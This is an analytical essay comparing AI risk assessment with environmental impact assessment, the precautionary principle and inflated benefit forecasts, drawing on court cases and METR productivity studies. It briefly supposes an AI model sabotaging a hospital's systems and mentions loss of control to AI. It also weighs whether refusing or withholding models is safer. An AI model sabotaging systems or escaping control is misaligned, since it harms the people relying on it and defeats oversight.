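Agencies didn't have to express the comparison in money. The Council on Environmental Quality told them not to use a monetary cost-benefit analysis to weigh the options when "there are important qualitative considerations". An agency that prepared one had to attach it and discuss how it related to the unquantified effects. This requirement followed from NEPA, which orders agencies to give appropriate consideration to environmental values that they can't yet quantify. The requirement addresses the problem in EPA's turbine analysis, where unpriced health effects were left out of the total.

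Leaving out monetary values didn't make the options easy to compare. When the Council proposed that agencies name the environmentally best option, some commenters asked whether clean water is preferable to clean air. The Council conceded that such judgments could be difficult, but it kept the requirement and let agencies name more than one option.

A record that concentrates on harm can also mislead. Bisbee (2004) complains that reviews of offshore wind farms looked more at direct, local damage than at indirect, regional benefits. In comments opposing Cape Wind, a project planned off Massachusetts, the most common issue was the effect on the scenery. Someone who reads only about the turbines' harms may forget that without the turbines, the region will get its electricity from another source.

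### What remains of NEPA since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order the Council had based its rules on. The Council withdrew the rules the next month, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. NEPA itself still requires agencies to write statements for major actions with significant effects and to study alternatives. But there is no longer a national rule against netting, so whether an agency may do it depends on that agency's own procedures.

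The Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies have to study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), opponents of a railway in Utah argued that regulators should have considered the oil drilling and refining it would encourage. The justices rejected that argument 8 to 0, as Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told lower courts to defer to agencies' reasonable choices. Even a faulty review doesn't always invalidate a project's approval, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

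Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025) shows that the Interior Department excludes effects that "would need to be initiated by a third party", as do the Transportation and Energy Departments and the Army Corps of Engineers. Most of the misuse that AI developers test for starts with a third party, so an AI risk assessment based on today's NEPA could leave out the harm caused by a terrorist who asks a model for help with a biological weapon.

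A 2023 amendment added foregone benefits by requiring agencies to analyse the environmental harm of not going ahead with a project, which partly answers Bisbee's complaint. But the Energy Department and the Army Corps need to consider only the harms of leaving a project unbuilt, while the Transportation Department also requires the benefits of leaving it unbuilt. A study that omits those benefits is tilted towards approval.

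The same amendment required agencies to let a project's sponsor write the statement under agency supervision. In 1978 the Council had allowed only agencies, or contractors they chose, to write full statements, because it saw a conflict of interest in applicants seeking a permit while "attempting impartially to analyze" its consequences. AI developers who write their own risk reports have the same conflict.

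### The EU's rule for protected nature sites

NEPA only requires agencies to examine a project's environmental effects, but Article 6 of the EU's Habitats Directive can stop a project. The directive, adopted in 1992, protects a network of nature sites. Authorities may approve a project only after establishing that it won't harm the "integrity" of a protected site, and the EU's Court of Justice has held since 2004 that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain on this point. This stage considers harms alone and places the burden of proof on the project.

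A dispute over a road around the Irish city of Galway shows how strict the test is. Ireland's planning board approved the road in 2008, although it would destroy about 1.5 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat, in a protected site that contained 270 hectares of it. The board thought the damage was severe but local. A campaigner, Peter Sweetman, challenged the approval, and in 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that permanently losing part of a habitat that a site exists to protect harms the site's integrity. Neither the size of the loss, about half of 1% of the pavement, nor the time drivers would save affected that conclusion.

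A project that fails can still go ahead under a narrow exception. It must have no alternative, and there must be "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can include social or economic ones. The government must also compensate for the damage, so that the network as a whole stays intact. For the most endangered habitats, including limestone pavement, a government that relies on economic reasons must first ask the European Commission for its opinion. Galway's planners avoided needing the exception by drawing a new route, with a tunnel to spare the protected pavement.

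The Netherlands did use the exception, to extend the port of Rotterdam into the North Sea. The Commission gave a favourable opinion in 2003. The port gained about 2,000 hectares of land. In return the Dutch restricted fishing that damages the seabed across about 25,000 hectares and built 35 hectares of new dunes.

Such cases are rare. In the directive's first two decades the Commission gave roughly 20 opinions, almost all favourable, though governments can use the exception without an opinion when the most endangered habitats aren't involved. The harm test stops few projects. A British government review in 2012 found that England's conservation agency received about 26,500 planning consultations a year and objected under these rules to fewer than 0.5% of them, or at most about 130. Developers resolved most of the objections by changing their plans. These figures don't include projects that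 were never proposed because of the rules.

The requirement that there be no alternative greatly narrows the exception. Suppose the fictional AI model had to meet it. The model exceeds the harm limit tenfold, but its developer could add safeguards that bring the risk just under the limit. If that version is feasible and does the same job, it counts as an alternative, so the exception isn't available and nobody needs to consider the $40 billion.

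Compensation is harder to transfer to AI. New dunes can more or less replace old ones, but an AI developer can't make up for a million deaths. An AI version of the exception would therefore lack one of its three safeguards for the risks that worry people most.

### Canada's public-interest decision

Canada assesses benefits much earlier. Under its Impact Assessment Act of 2019, assessors study a project's positive and negative consequences for health, society and the economy as well as for nature. Ministers then decide whether the harms are in the public interest. They consider how much the project contributes to sustainability, how serious the harms are, what would reduce them, the effects on Indigenous peoples' rights, and Canada's environmental and climate commitments.

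In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada held that most of this scheme exceeded the federal government's powers. Parliament amended the act in 2024, and the government now decides on a project in two steps. It first determines whether the harms within federal jurisdiction are likely to be significant to some extent. If they are, it then decides whether the public interest justifies them.

This resembles the EU's order of questions, but the second question is much easier to satisfy. Canadian assessors look at alternatives, but the government can approve a project even if a less harmful one exists, and it doesn't have to compensate for the damage in kind. The act doesn't assign weights to the factors, so two ministers could read the same report and reach opposite decisions. They must publish detailed reasons, which gives critics something specific to dispute. Anthropic's determination that its models'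 benefits outweigh their risks is closest to this kind of test, except that Anthropic is both the applicant and the decision-maker.

### How accurate were the predictions?

All of these systems depend on forecasts, and the follow-up studies are discouraging. In the early 1980s, researchers at the University of Aberdeen checked assessments of four large British developments, including oil terminals and a reservoir. They found 791 predictions but could test only 77, because the others were too vague or nobody had collected the data. They judged 57 probably accurate, which is 74% of the predictions they could test and 7% of the total.

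In 1987, the political scientist Paul Culhane and colleagues reported on 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements. Fewer than 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, often because they were too vague to be proven wrong.

In a 1991 Australian study, Ralf Buckley examined only numerical predictions. He scored each one by the ratio between the predicted and actual impact, with 100% meaning a perfect match. The average score was 44%. Predictions that overstated the damage scored 53%, while those that understated it scored 33%, the score a prediction gets when the actual damage is three times the forecast.

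These studies are old, and methods for modelling noise and air pollution have improved since. They also concern fairly ordinary effects, so the percentages are not direct evidence about the odds of an AI catastrophe. But the assessors had advantages that AI developers lack. They could measure a river before anyone built a dam, and they could look at earlier dams.

Errors of this size justify a wide safety margin. Suppose the limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. A model passes if its developer estimates the risk at 0.5 in 100,000, but if the true risk is three times the estimate, it is 1.5 in 100,000 and the model should have failed. Net-benefit appraisal also requires a forecast of the benefits, which has its own errors.

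The British and American results also suggest that vagueness is as serious a problem as error. Nobody can audit a rating such as "very low". A developer could instead predict how many users will get past a particular filter in the next six months, and then publish the actual number.

### Which parts carry over to AI?

Researchers have proposed impact assessments for algorithms since at least 2018, when Reisman, Schultz and colleagues offered public agencies a framework "similar to an environmental impact assessment" in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*. Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions is one official version. Environmental assessment is an attractive model partly for political reasons. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* credits it with giving affected communities a voice and scientists a role, so that lawmakers didn't have to understand every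 pollutant themselves.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied the history of impact assessment in several fields. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, they argue that choices about which effects count, who does the assessing and whom they consult determine what kind of accountability results. Jacob Metcalf and the same colleagues also distinguish impacts from harms. An impact is a measurable stand-in for a harm, and it may be a poor one. An airport study can measure decibels without capturing what it is like to live under the flight path. A hiring tool can have equal error rates for every group and still humiliate the people it wrongly rejects. Metcalf and colleagues want the people affected to help choose the measures.

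Consulting the people affected is easier if you know who they are. Environmental assessment usually starts from a place, and the 1978 rules directed agencies to judge a site-specific project mainly by its effects "in the locale", where officials could notify the neighbours and hold a meeting. A general-purpose AI model has no locale, because its users live almost everywhere. But a particular use of the model can affect a group that is much easier to identify. The hospital in the earlier example knows who applies for its jobs and could ask them what they think of its ranking software. Local consultation is therefore better suited to organisations that use AI than to companies that build the models.

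The timetable doesn't fit either. Even under the 2023 deadlines, a full environmental statement can take two years, while Anthropic revises its Risk Reports every three to six months. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) compares environmental statements with AI developers' documents and concludes that developers should keep updating their records as a system changes. This is right for models that run on a company's own servers, because the company can act on what it learns by adding a safeguard or withdrawing the model. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is hard to reverse, like building a dam, so most of the useful assessment has to happen before release and the slower environmental approach makes more sense.

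Access to information is the hardest difference between environmental and AI assessment to overcome. A government scientist can sample a river without the dam builder's help, but only an AI developer knows how it trained a model and what its staff noticed along the way. For this reason, Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, expects firms to have considerable discretion and thinks regulation can't work without their cooperation. He also warns that firms' incentives can undermine rules that rely on good faith. He suggests that regulators learn where the "pause points" in development are, so that they ask for documents when firms are able to produce them.

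The old NEPA rules partly addressed this problem. An agency could use information from an applicant, but it had to evaluate that information independently, take responsibility for its accuracy and name the people who had checked it. It also needed enough in-house expertise to judge other people's work. An AI regulator could adopt all of these rules, but it would need staff who can test a frontier model themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute's staff did with Astra.

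## Does ignoring benefits make a precautionary rule contradict itself?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a rule requiring precaution against every possible harm contradicts itself, because refusing a technology can cause harm too. This is a deeper objection than that some harm-only rules, such as the ban on cancer-causing dyes, have worked badly, because legislators can redraft a bad rule.

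He criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The principle has many versions, and the objection refutes only some of them.

### Weak and strong versions

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known weak version. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures". This rule is about how to treat uncertain evidence. It sets no limit on harm, and the term "cost-effective" leaves governments free to consider costs. A government could follow it and still use net-benefit appraisal for every decision, as long as the appraisal included dangers that scientists hadn't confirmed.

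A 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin produced a strong version of the precautionary rule. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

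The Wingspread statement doesn't mention benefits, so it is much closer to harm-only screening. But it sets no minimum size or probability of harm, so any threat can trigger it, and a developer can't tell how much proof would be enough.

Sunstein also describes versions of the precautionary rule that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished, including two that amount to harm-only screening. One keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, and American air quality limits resemble this version. The other is stricter, with a limit close to zero. It prohibits an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

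Sunstein accepts the weak versions. He thinks they are truisms, but useful ones, because some companies demand unambiguous proof of harm before they accept regulation. He attacks the strong principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive.

### The argument that the strong principle forbids everything

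Sunstein's argument has four steps:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Refusing or restricting a technology is also a step, and it usually creates risks of this kind.
3. The principle therefore forbids refusing the technology, allowing it, and everything in between.
4. It seems to give guidance only because the people who use it overlook some of the risks.

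Refusal can create risks by taking away a benefit. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Refusal can also push people towards something worse. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, the head of the EPA worried that the cost would close some local water companies and that their customers would then dig private wells, which could contain even more arsenic.

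Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) collects case studies of this problem. They call the danger a regulator sets out to reduce the "target risk", and any danger the regulator creates by doing so a "countervailing risk". Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998) gives the example of airbags. By 1997, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A regulator who looked only at the deaths airbags caused might have banned them, a net loss of 132 lives. If the regulator had looked only at the total, they might have left the design alone, and airbags would have kept killing children. Wiener preferred a "smart" airbag that would save more adults and kill fewer children. He calls a change that reduces both risks "risk-superior".

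Wiener doesn't vouch for every example of a countervailing risk, and thinks some claims are exaggerated. He is almost sure that three decades of American risk regulation helped more than they hurt. His work supports Sunstein's claim that refusals often carry risks, but not the idea that those risks are usually as large as the ones regulators prevent. But if a principle has no threshold, even a tiny countervailing risk is enough to produce the contradiction Sunstein describes.

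### Do people who favour precaution overlook risks?

Sunstein uses psychology to explain why a useless principle is so popular. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice what a technology might take from them more than what it might give. They tend to believe that nature is benign, and they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They sometimes react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. They also look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it.

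These habits are real, but most of the research Sunstein cites concerns the judgments of ordinary people, not of regulators applying the principle. Some of the habits may also reflect reasonable preferences. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble loses only $19.80 on average. Paying an extra 20 cents to avoid a large loss is hard to call a mistake, and people buy insurance for the same reason.

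The same habits could also make people too relaxed about AI. Hundreds of millions of people can see what a chatbot does for them every day, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. If people judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, they will underrate the risk of one.

### Can a better definition remove the contradiction?

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the general problem the dilemma objection, according to which weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. He thinks several popular replies fail.

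Another philosopher, Per Sandin, suggests applying the principle only to the danger under discussion. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the possibility of breeding resistant bacteria belongs to a different discussion. This removes the contradiction, and harm-only screening does something similar when it tests a product but not the decision to refuse it. But the side effects that a consistent rule ignores can still kill people, and Steel argues that nobody has given a good reason to ignore a precaution's side effects when they are plausible and significant.

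Others require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. The philosopher Neil Manson showed why this is necessary. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, it also counts against the precaution, since someone can always imagine a way for the precaution itself to lead to disaster. Hopster notes that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the principle to "realistic outcomes". This excludes fanciful disasters, but as Steel points out, the principle still contradicts itself whenever there is equally good evidence that the precaution would do serious harm.

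Gardiner also narrows the principle much further. In Steel's summary, he requires precaution when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it sacrifices very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. His rule is consistent, but almost any sensible rule would lead to the same decision in cases this easy. Few decisions about releasing an AI model are that easy. Withholding a model can sacrifice a great deal, and it doesn't guarantee safety if a competitor is about to release a similar one. A safeguard that sacrifices little, such as a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, comes closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions.

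Manson's analysis suggests a more useful repair. He breaks a precautionary principle into three parts: the harm it covers, the evidence that triggers it, and the remedy it requires. Steel adds a consistency requirement that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Among precautions that meet this requirement, he prefers the least costly.

Suppose the fictional AI model from earlier would also save 500 lives a year through better medical diagnosis. Releasing it still fails the test, because the yearly chance of a single event killing a million people would be ten times the limit. Refusing it would mean losing those 500 lives a year, but it wouldn't add to the chance of such an event. Refusal therefore passes the test, and the rule gives a clear answer.

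The answer may still be wrong. The catastrophe accounts for only 100 expected deaths a year, so an official who compared averages would release the model, expecting it to save 400 more people a year than it killed. Consistency doesn't settle whether the risk of a million deaths at once should count for more than 100 expected deaths a year.

The contradiction returns if withholding the model affects the risk of the same kind of catastrophe. Suppose the model would help doctors contain natural epidemics, cutting the yearly chance of one that kills a million people by 2 in 10,000. Withholding it would leave the public with an avoidable risk of 20 times the limit, while releasing it would add a risk of 10 times the limit. Both options break the rule, so the regulator has to choose the smaller risk and release the model, but it can do this without weighing the model's $40 billion in other benefits.

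### Is causing harm worse than failing to help?

Some philosophers defend the focus on harm by arguing that duties not to injure people are stronger than duties to help them. Most of us think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them. By the same reasoning, a company whose model helps a terrorist kill people has done something worse than a company that keeps a useful model to itself, which has only failed to help.

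Steel replies that this argument doesn't suit regulation. A government that bans a product is acting, so any deaths from the ban are harms it causes. When it bans the product to protect the public from what somebody else makes, it is fulfilling a duty to help. If duties not to harm come first, the government should perhaps not ban the product.

This reply is weaker against a developer's decision to withhold a model, because the developer is choosing between doing something dangerous and doing nothing. It may also be too strong when applied to governments. If the police stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, the patient inside may die, but few people would equate this with attacking the patient.

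Even if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, benefits still count. Suppose a regulator decides that a death the model causes matters ten times as much as one it fails to prevent. The fictional model's 100 expected deaths then count as 1,000, more than the 500 lives it saves, so the regulator refuses it. If the model saved 2,000 lives a year, the regulator would release it. This is net-benefit appraisal with a penalty on harm. The moral distinction supports harm-only screening only if the regulator gives no weight at all to the lives the model could save, which is much harder to defend.

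### Sam Altman's case for accepting some harm

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people's agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He wouldn't trade those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. But he said the world shouldn't accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

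Altman's position therefore resembles a two-stage test that limits catastrophic harm regardless of benefits and weighs benefits against harms for the rest. Someone who wants a harm-only limit for catastrophes could agree with most of it.

He disagrees with people who think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic, whose proposals for regulation he was discussing, answered that its rules would apply only to the most advanced models. Altman had raised a related worry in August, that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else with no say (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). If Altman is right, refusing public access does harm that a figure like the fictional model's $40 billion doesn't include.

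The contradiction Sunstein identifies gives Altman limited support. The strong precautionary principle protects health, safety and the environment. Much of what people would lose without AI, such as convenience, income and agency, falls outside those categories, so losing it doesn't trigger the principle. Altman needs a separate argument that such benefits can outweigh harm to other people.

His argument is also weaker when an inexpensive safeguard could remove the harm. Benefits that the public would keep with the safeguard in place are no reason to leave it out, and the FTC's unfairness test treats them the same way. "Some harm" is worth accepting only if preventing it would do more harm than good. Altman, whose company sells the product, predicts that the good will far exceed the bad, but that doesn't show which harms meet that condition.

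### Giving defenders access to hacking tools

Sunstein's argument fits this case better because refusing a model that is good at hacking can increase the harm the refusal is meant to prevent. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI aims to get its best models for security work to trusted defenders quickly, with "controls that scale with risk".

Suppose attackers will get an equally capable model from another source in six months. If OpenAI withholds its model from everybody, hospitals and power companies will face those attackers unprepared. If it releases the model to everybody, attackers can start today. If it gives access only to defenders, they will have six months to find and repair weaknesses. Restricted access could then be risk-superior, like the better airbag.

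That argument holds only if defenders make the repairs in time, the company keeps attackers out, and attackers are likely to get a similar tool soon. If attackers are unlikely to get one soon, the developer may be creating the danger it offers protection against. Even when all three conditions hold, the argument supports giving access to defenders, not a general release.

The need for defence could also justify almost any new model, since each stronger attacker seems to require a stronger defender. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that powerful AI will be necessary for defence, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2026).

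The attacks that defenders prevent are a benefit of the same kind as the harm, so assessors can compare the two without deciding how many scientific discoveries are worth one attack on a hospital.

### Can the benefits wait?

Supporters of a harm limit can reply that most refusals are temporary. If a regulator turns down a model that was safe, it can approve the model a year later, and the public loses only that year's benefits. But it can't undo the deaths if it approves a model that causes a catastrophe. For the fictional model, a year's delay would cost a net $35 billion before counting the catastrophe.

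This is a good answer for benefits such as cheaper software, but not for treatments that people die waiting for. If the model would save 500 patients a year, then 500 patients die because of a year's delay, and saving 500 different people the following year doesn't make up for it. Multiple sclerosis patients who lost access to natalizumab in 2005 could get it again the next year, but a relapse in the meantime could leave lasting damage.

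These losses fall on a fairly small group of sick people, while a limit on catastrophic risk protects everyone, including them. The losses are also hard to see. Doctors may trace a death to a drug's side effects, but when a patient dies waiting for a drug, they record the disease as the cause. The regulator is therefore much more likely to hear about the mistake of approving a harmful drug than the mistake of delaying a helpful one.

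Regulators can reduce this loss by making exceptions. For example, the FDA lets some seriously ill patients take experimental drugs before approval. An AI regulator could let hospitals use a model for diagnosis, under supervision, before deciding whether to allow its public release. This would work best if most of the danger came from members of the public misusing the model. It would offer less protection against a model that might sabotage the hospital's own systems.

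A delay is also useful only if it reduces the risk. A year spent testing a model or building safeguards may do so, but a year without either just postpones the same risk. Refusals can also last a long time, as the Delaney Clause's block on some safer pesticides did. A regulator that refuses a model should therefore specify what evidence would change its decision and when it will look again. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how quickly the risk falls, and economists have tried to model this.

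### Which harm-only rules survive?

Sunstein's argument defeats a rule that blocks any action posing a plausible threat. Applying the rule only to new technologies removes the contradiction, but leaves no good reason to ignore the harm that blocking them causes.

A rule that limits a specific, very large harm doesn't contradict itself if refusing the system doesn't create a comparable risk. Sunstein himself writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although that is only one expected death. His objection isn't a reason to reject a ceiling on such risks, but it does mean the regulator has to check what would happen without the system, including whether people would switch to something more dangerous.

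Limits on smaller harms are defensible when people lose little by obeying them, as with a dye that has a good substitute or an AI feature that a developer can easily make safer. They are much harder to defend when the system prevents the same harm that it causes. Suppose a medical model gives fatal advice to 50 people a year and saves 500 others. A limit of 10 deaths a year would block it, for a net loss of 450 lives a year. A regulator should at least compare the deaths the model causes with those it prevents, even if it ignores the money the model saves.

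A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers can also avoid contradicting itself, if developers can meet that burden. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle because it makes firms research the dangers of their own products. No developer can prove that a model is harmless, but a developer might be able to show that a particular risk is below a stated limit. If no available test can show even that, the limit amounts to a ban, and the regulator has to justify the ban by comparing the harm it would prevent with what people would lose.

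## Can inflated benefit claims distort the result?

Weighing benefits against harms requires an estimate of what people would lose without the system, and that estimate usually comes from whoever wants the system approved. Planners of railways and dams have often promised more than they delivered, and programmers have misjudged how much AI helps them.

Inflated benefit claims are more likely to change the result when the claimed benefits only slightly exceed the harms. The fictional model's harms come to $6.3 billion a year, so even if its developer had overstated the $40 billion in benefits sixfold, the model would still do more good than harm. If the developer of a less useful model with the same harms claimed $8 billion in benefits, overstating them by a third would be enough to win approval for a model that does more harm than good.

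### Optimism, exaggeration and luck

Forecasters can overestimate a project's benefits in good faith. Sponsors can also exaggerate them on purpose, because they want the approval and may have moved on by the time anyone checks. But estimates can mislead even when nobody is biased. An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the errors happened to favour it. A regulator who approves the projects with the highest estimates will therefore pick too many whose estimates were high by chance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

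Suppose a regulator reviews many AI systems whose true net benefits average zero. Analysts estimate each one honestly, and their errors also average zero. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best guess of a system's true value is

estimate × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the best guess at the true value is half the estimate. For an estimate of +$15 billion a year, that is $7.5 billion. But if the sponsor added $10 billion to reach that figure, the analysts' own estimate was only $5 billion, and the best guess is $2.5 billion, a sixth of the number the regulator sees.

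Chance errors in the estimates can seriously distort the result even when sponsors are honest. If this regulator approves every system with a positive estimate and nobody exaggerates, a quarter of the approved systems still do more harm than good. As a group, the approved systems deliver half of their estimated net benefit, so a shortfall doesn't prove that anybody lied.

The correction can also raise an estimate. If similar systems had turned out to be worth $20 billion on average, an estimate of $15 billion would imply a true value of $17.5 billion. The regulator needs a record of similar systems to know which way to adjust, and for new kinds of AI there may not be one.

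Harm-only screening has the same weakness. The systems that pass a harm limit will include too many whose assessors happened to underestimate the harm.

### Forecasts for railways, roads and dams

The best-known evidence comes from public works. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public projects. On average, railways cost 40% more than planned and brought 34% less benefit. With those average errors, a railway forecast to bring $2 of benefits for every dollar spent would have brought about 94 cents. Roads came closer to their forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Bester estimate that forecasts typically overstate the benefit-cost ratio by 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project.

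Most of the error was in the costs, which ran roughly 40% over forecast on average across all types of project, while benefits came in only 6% below. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that the samples for benefits are small. Only 327 of the projects have data on both costs and benefits, so nobody can compare the forecast benefit-cost ratio with the actual one for the rest.

The database isn't freely available and mixes figures from primary and secondary sources, so outsiders can't easily check the results. In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport costs. They argued that comparing the final cost with an early budget treats later changes to a project's design as forecasting errors, and that an overrun can't show that planners lied.

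They have a point about lying, since the calculation above produces a large shortfall even when planners are honest. Researchers need other evidence to separate exaggeration, optimism and luck. Deliberate exaggeration should grow with what the sponsor stands to gain, while honest optimism should also affect forecasters who gain nothing. Luck should average out across all proposed projects, but researchers can't measure the results of the ones regulators turned down, because they were never built.

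### Two court cases about inflated benefits

American courts have rejected environmental impact statements for overstating a project's benefits. In two of these cases, the judges didn't need evidence that anyone had meant to deceive.

The first concerned a dam in West Virginia that would create a 305-acre lake. Officials put its benefits at $6.9 million a year and its costs at $3.4 million. Recreation made up $2.2 million of the benefits, or about 32%. Government specialists had advised counting only net recreation, which meant subtracting visits that people would otherwise have made to other lakes and any river use lost because of the dam. The contract with the two university professors who did the study required this too. The professors calculated the gross figure anyway, and officials put it in the impact statement.

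The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Glickman* (1996) that relying on inflated estimates of a project's benefits broke the law. Such estimates can lead officials to approve a project they would otherwise have rejected for its environmental harm, and can also mislead the public.

The mistake may not have changed the result. A dissenting judge pointed out that the dam's benefits exceeded its costs even without recreation, and the official figures without recreation were $4.7 million in benefits and $3.4 million in costs. The majority looked instead at how officials had used the estimate of recreation benefits. The officials had chosen the size of the lake to suit recreation, and had cited recreation as a reason to expect benefits to exceed costs.

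The agencies then redid the calculation. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Hughes River Watershed Conservancy v. Johnson* (1999) records that the new net recreation benefits were about $2.6 million, more than the gross figure the court had rejected. The new figure used 1996 prices and included "non-use values", the benefits people can get from a lake without visiting it. The court accepted it and upheld the dam. When a court orders a sponsor to correct one error, the sponsor can still look for other benefits to add.

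An AI developer would make the professors' mistake if it counted work that customers would otherwise have done with a competitor's model.

The second case was about logging in Alaska's Tongass National Forest. Two economists projected demand for 110 million board feet of timber a year in their middle scenario (a board foot is a piece of wood a foot square and an inch thick). The projection covered all the timber, but the Forest Service thought it covered only logs suitable for lumber and raised the figure to 212 million. It then adopted a plan allowing average sales of up to 267 million a year, and used the mistaken demand figure to predict jobs and earnings. The Forest Service interpreted the projection correctly in one appendix but didn't fix the economics section.

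The Forest Service admitted the mistake and called it harmless. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Forest Service* (2005), the Ninth Circuit required the agency to show that the error clearly had no bearing on the decision, and it couldn't. The court calculated that a comparable ceiling using the correct figures would have been about 139 million board feet, roughly half of what the plan allowed.

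In 2025, after both rulings, the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews, so challenges like these would probably be harder to win now.

### Do AI tools deliver what people expect?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The researchers paid 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

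These programmers weren't selling an AI product, so their optimism looks honest. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively, although the researchers had offered to pay them for accuracy.

The result applies to tools that are now long out of date. From August 2025, the organisation ran a second study with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were also consistent with no change. The true gains were probably larger, because more programmers declined to take part to avoid working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A measured benefit can therefore be too low, and anyone in 2026 who still cited the 19%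 slowdown was understating what AI could do.

Survey answers also depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they aren't worth much. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mistakes, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

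In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* used a design that avoids some of these problems. Everyone did the same task, and the researchers randomly gave each person either a newer Claude model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Release decisions need this kind of comparison because it measures what a new model adds over an existing one. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the gain could be very different in a hospital or school.

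Faster work also may not benefit anyone else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers a year earlier. With all the tools together, programmers saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases of finished software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

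For AI agents that work alongside a programmer, a company could truthfully advertise either a 741% rise in lines of code or a 20% rise in releases.

The gap between 180% and 30% makes AI look slightly less useful than it is. According to MIT's Sloan business school, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because these can't release software directly. The study also missed most of the software that companies build for their own use. But *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in data from 718 firms. AI made programmers more productive at writing code, but when they used AI agents, their colleagues spent longer reviewing the code and sent more of it back.

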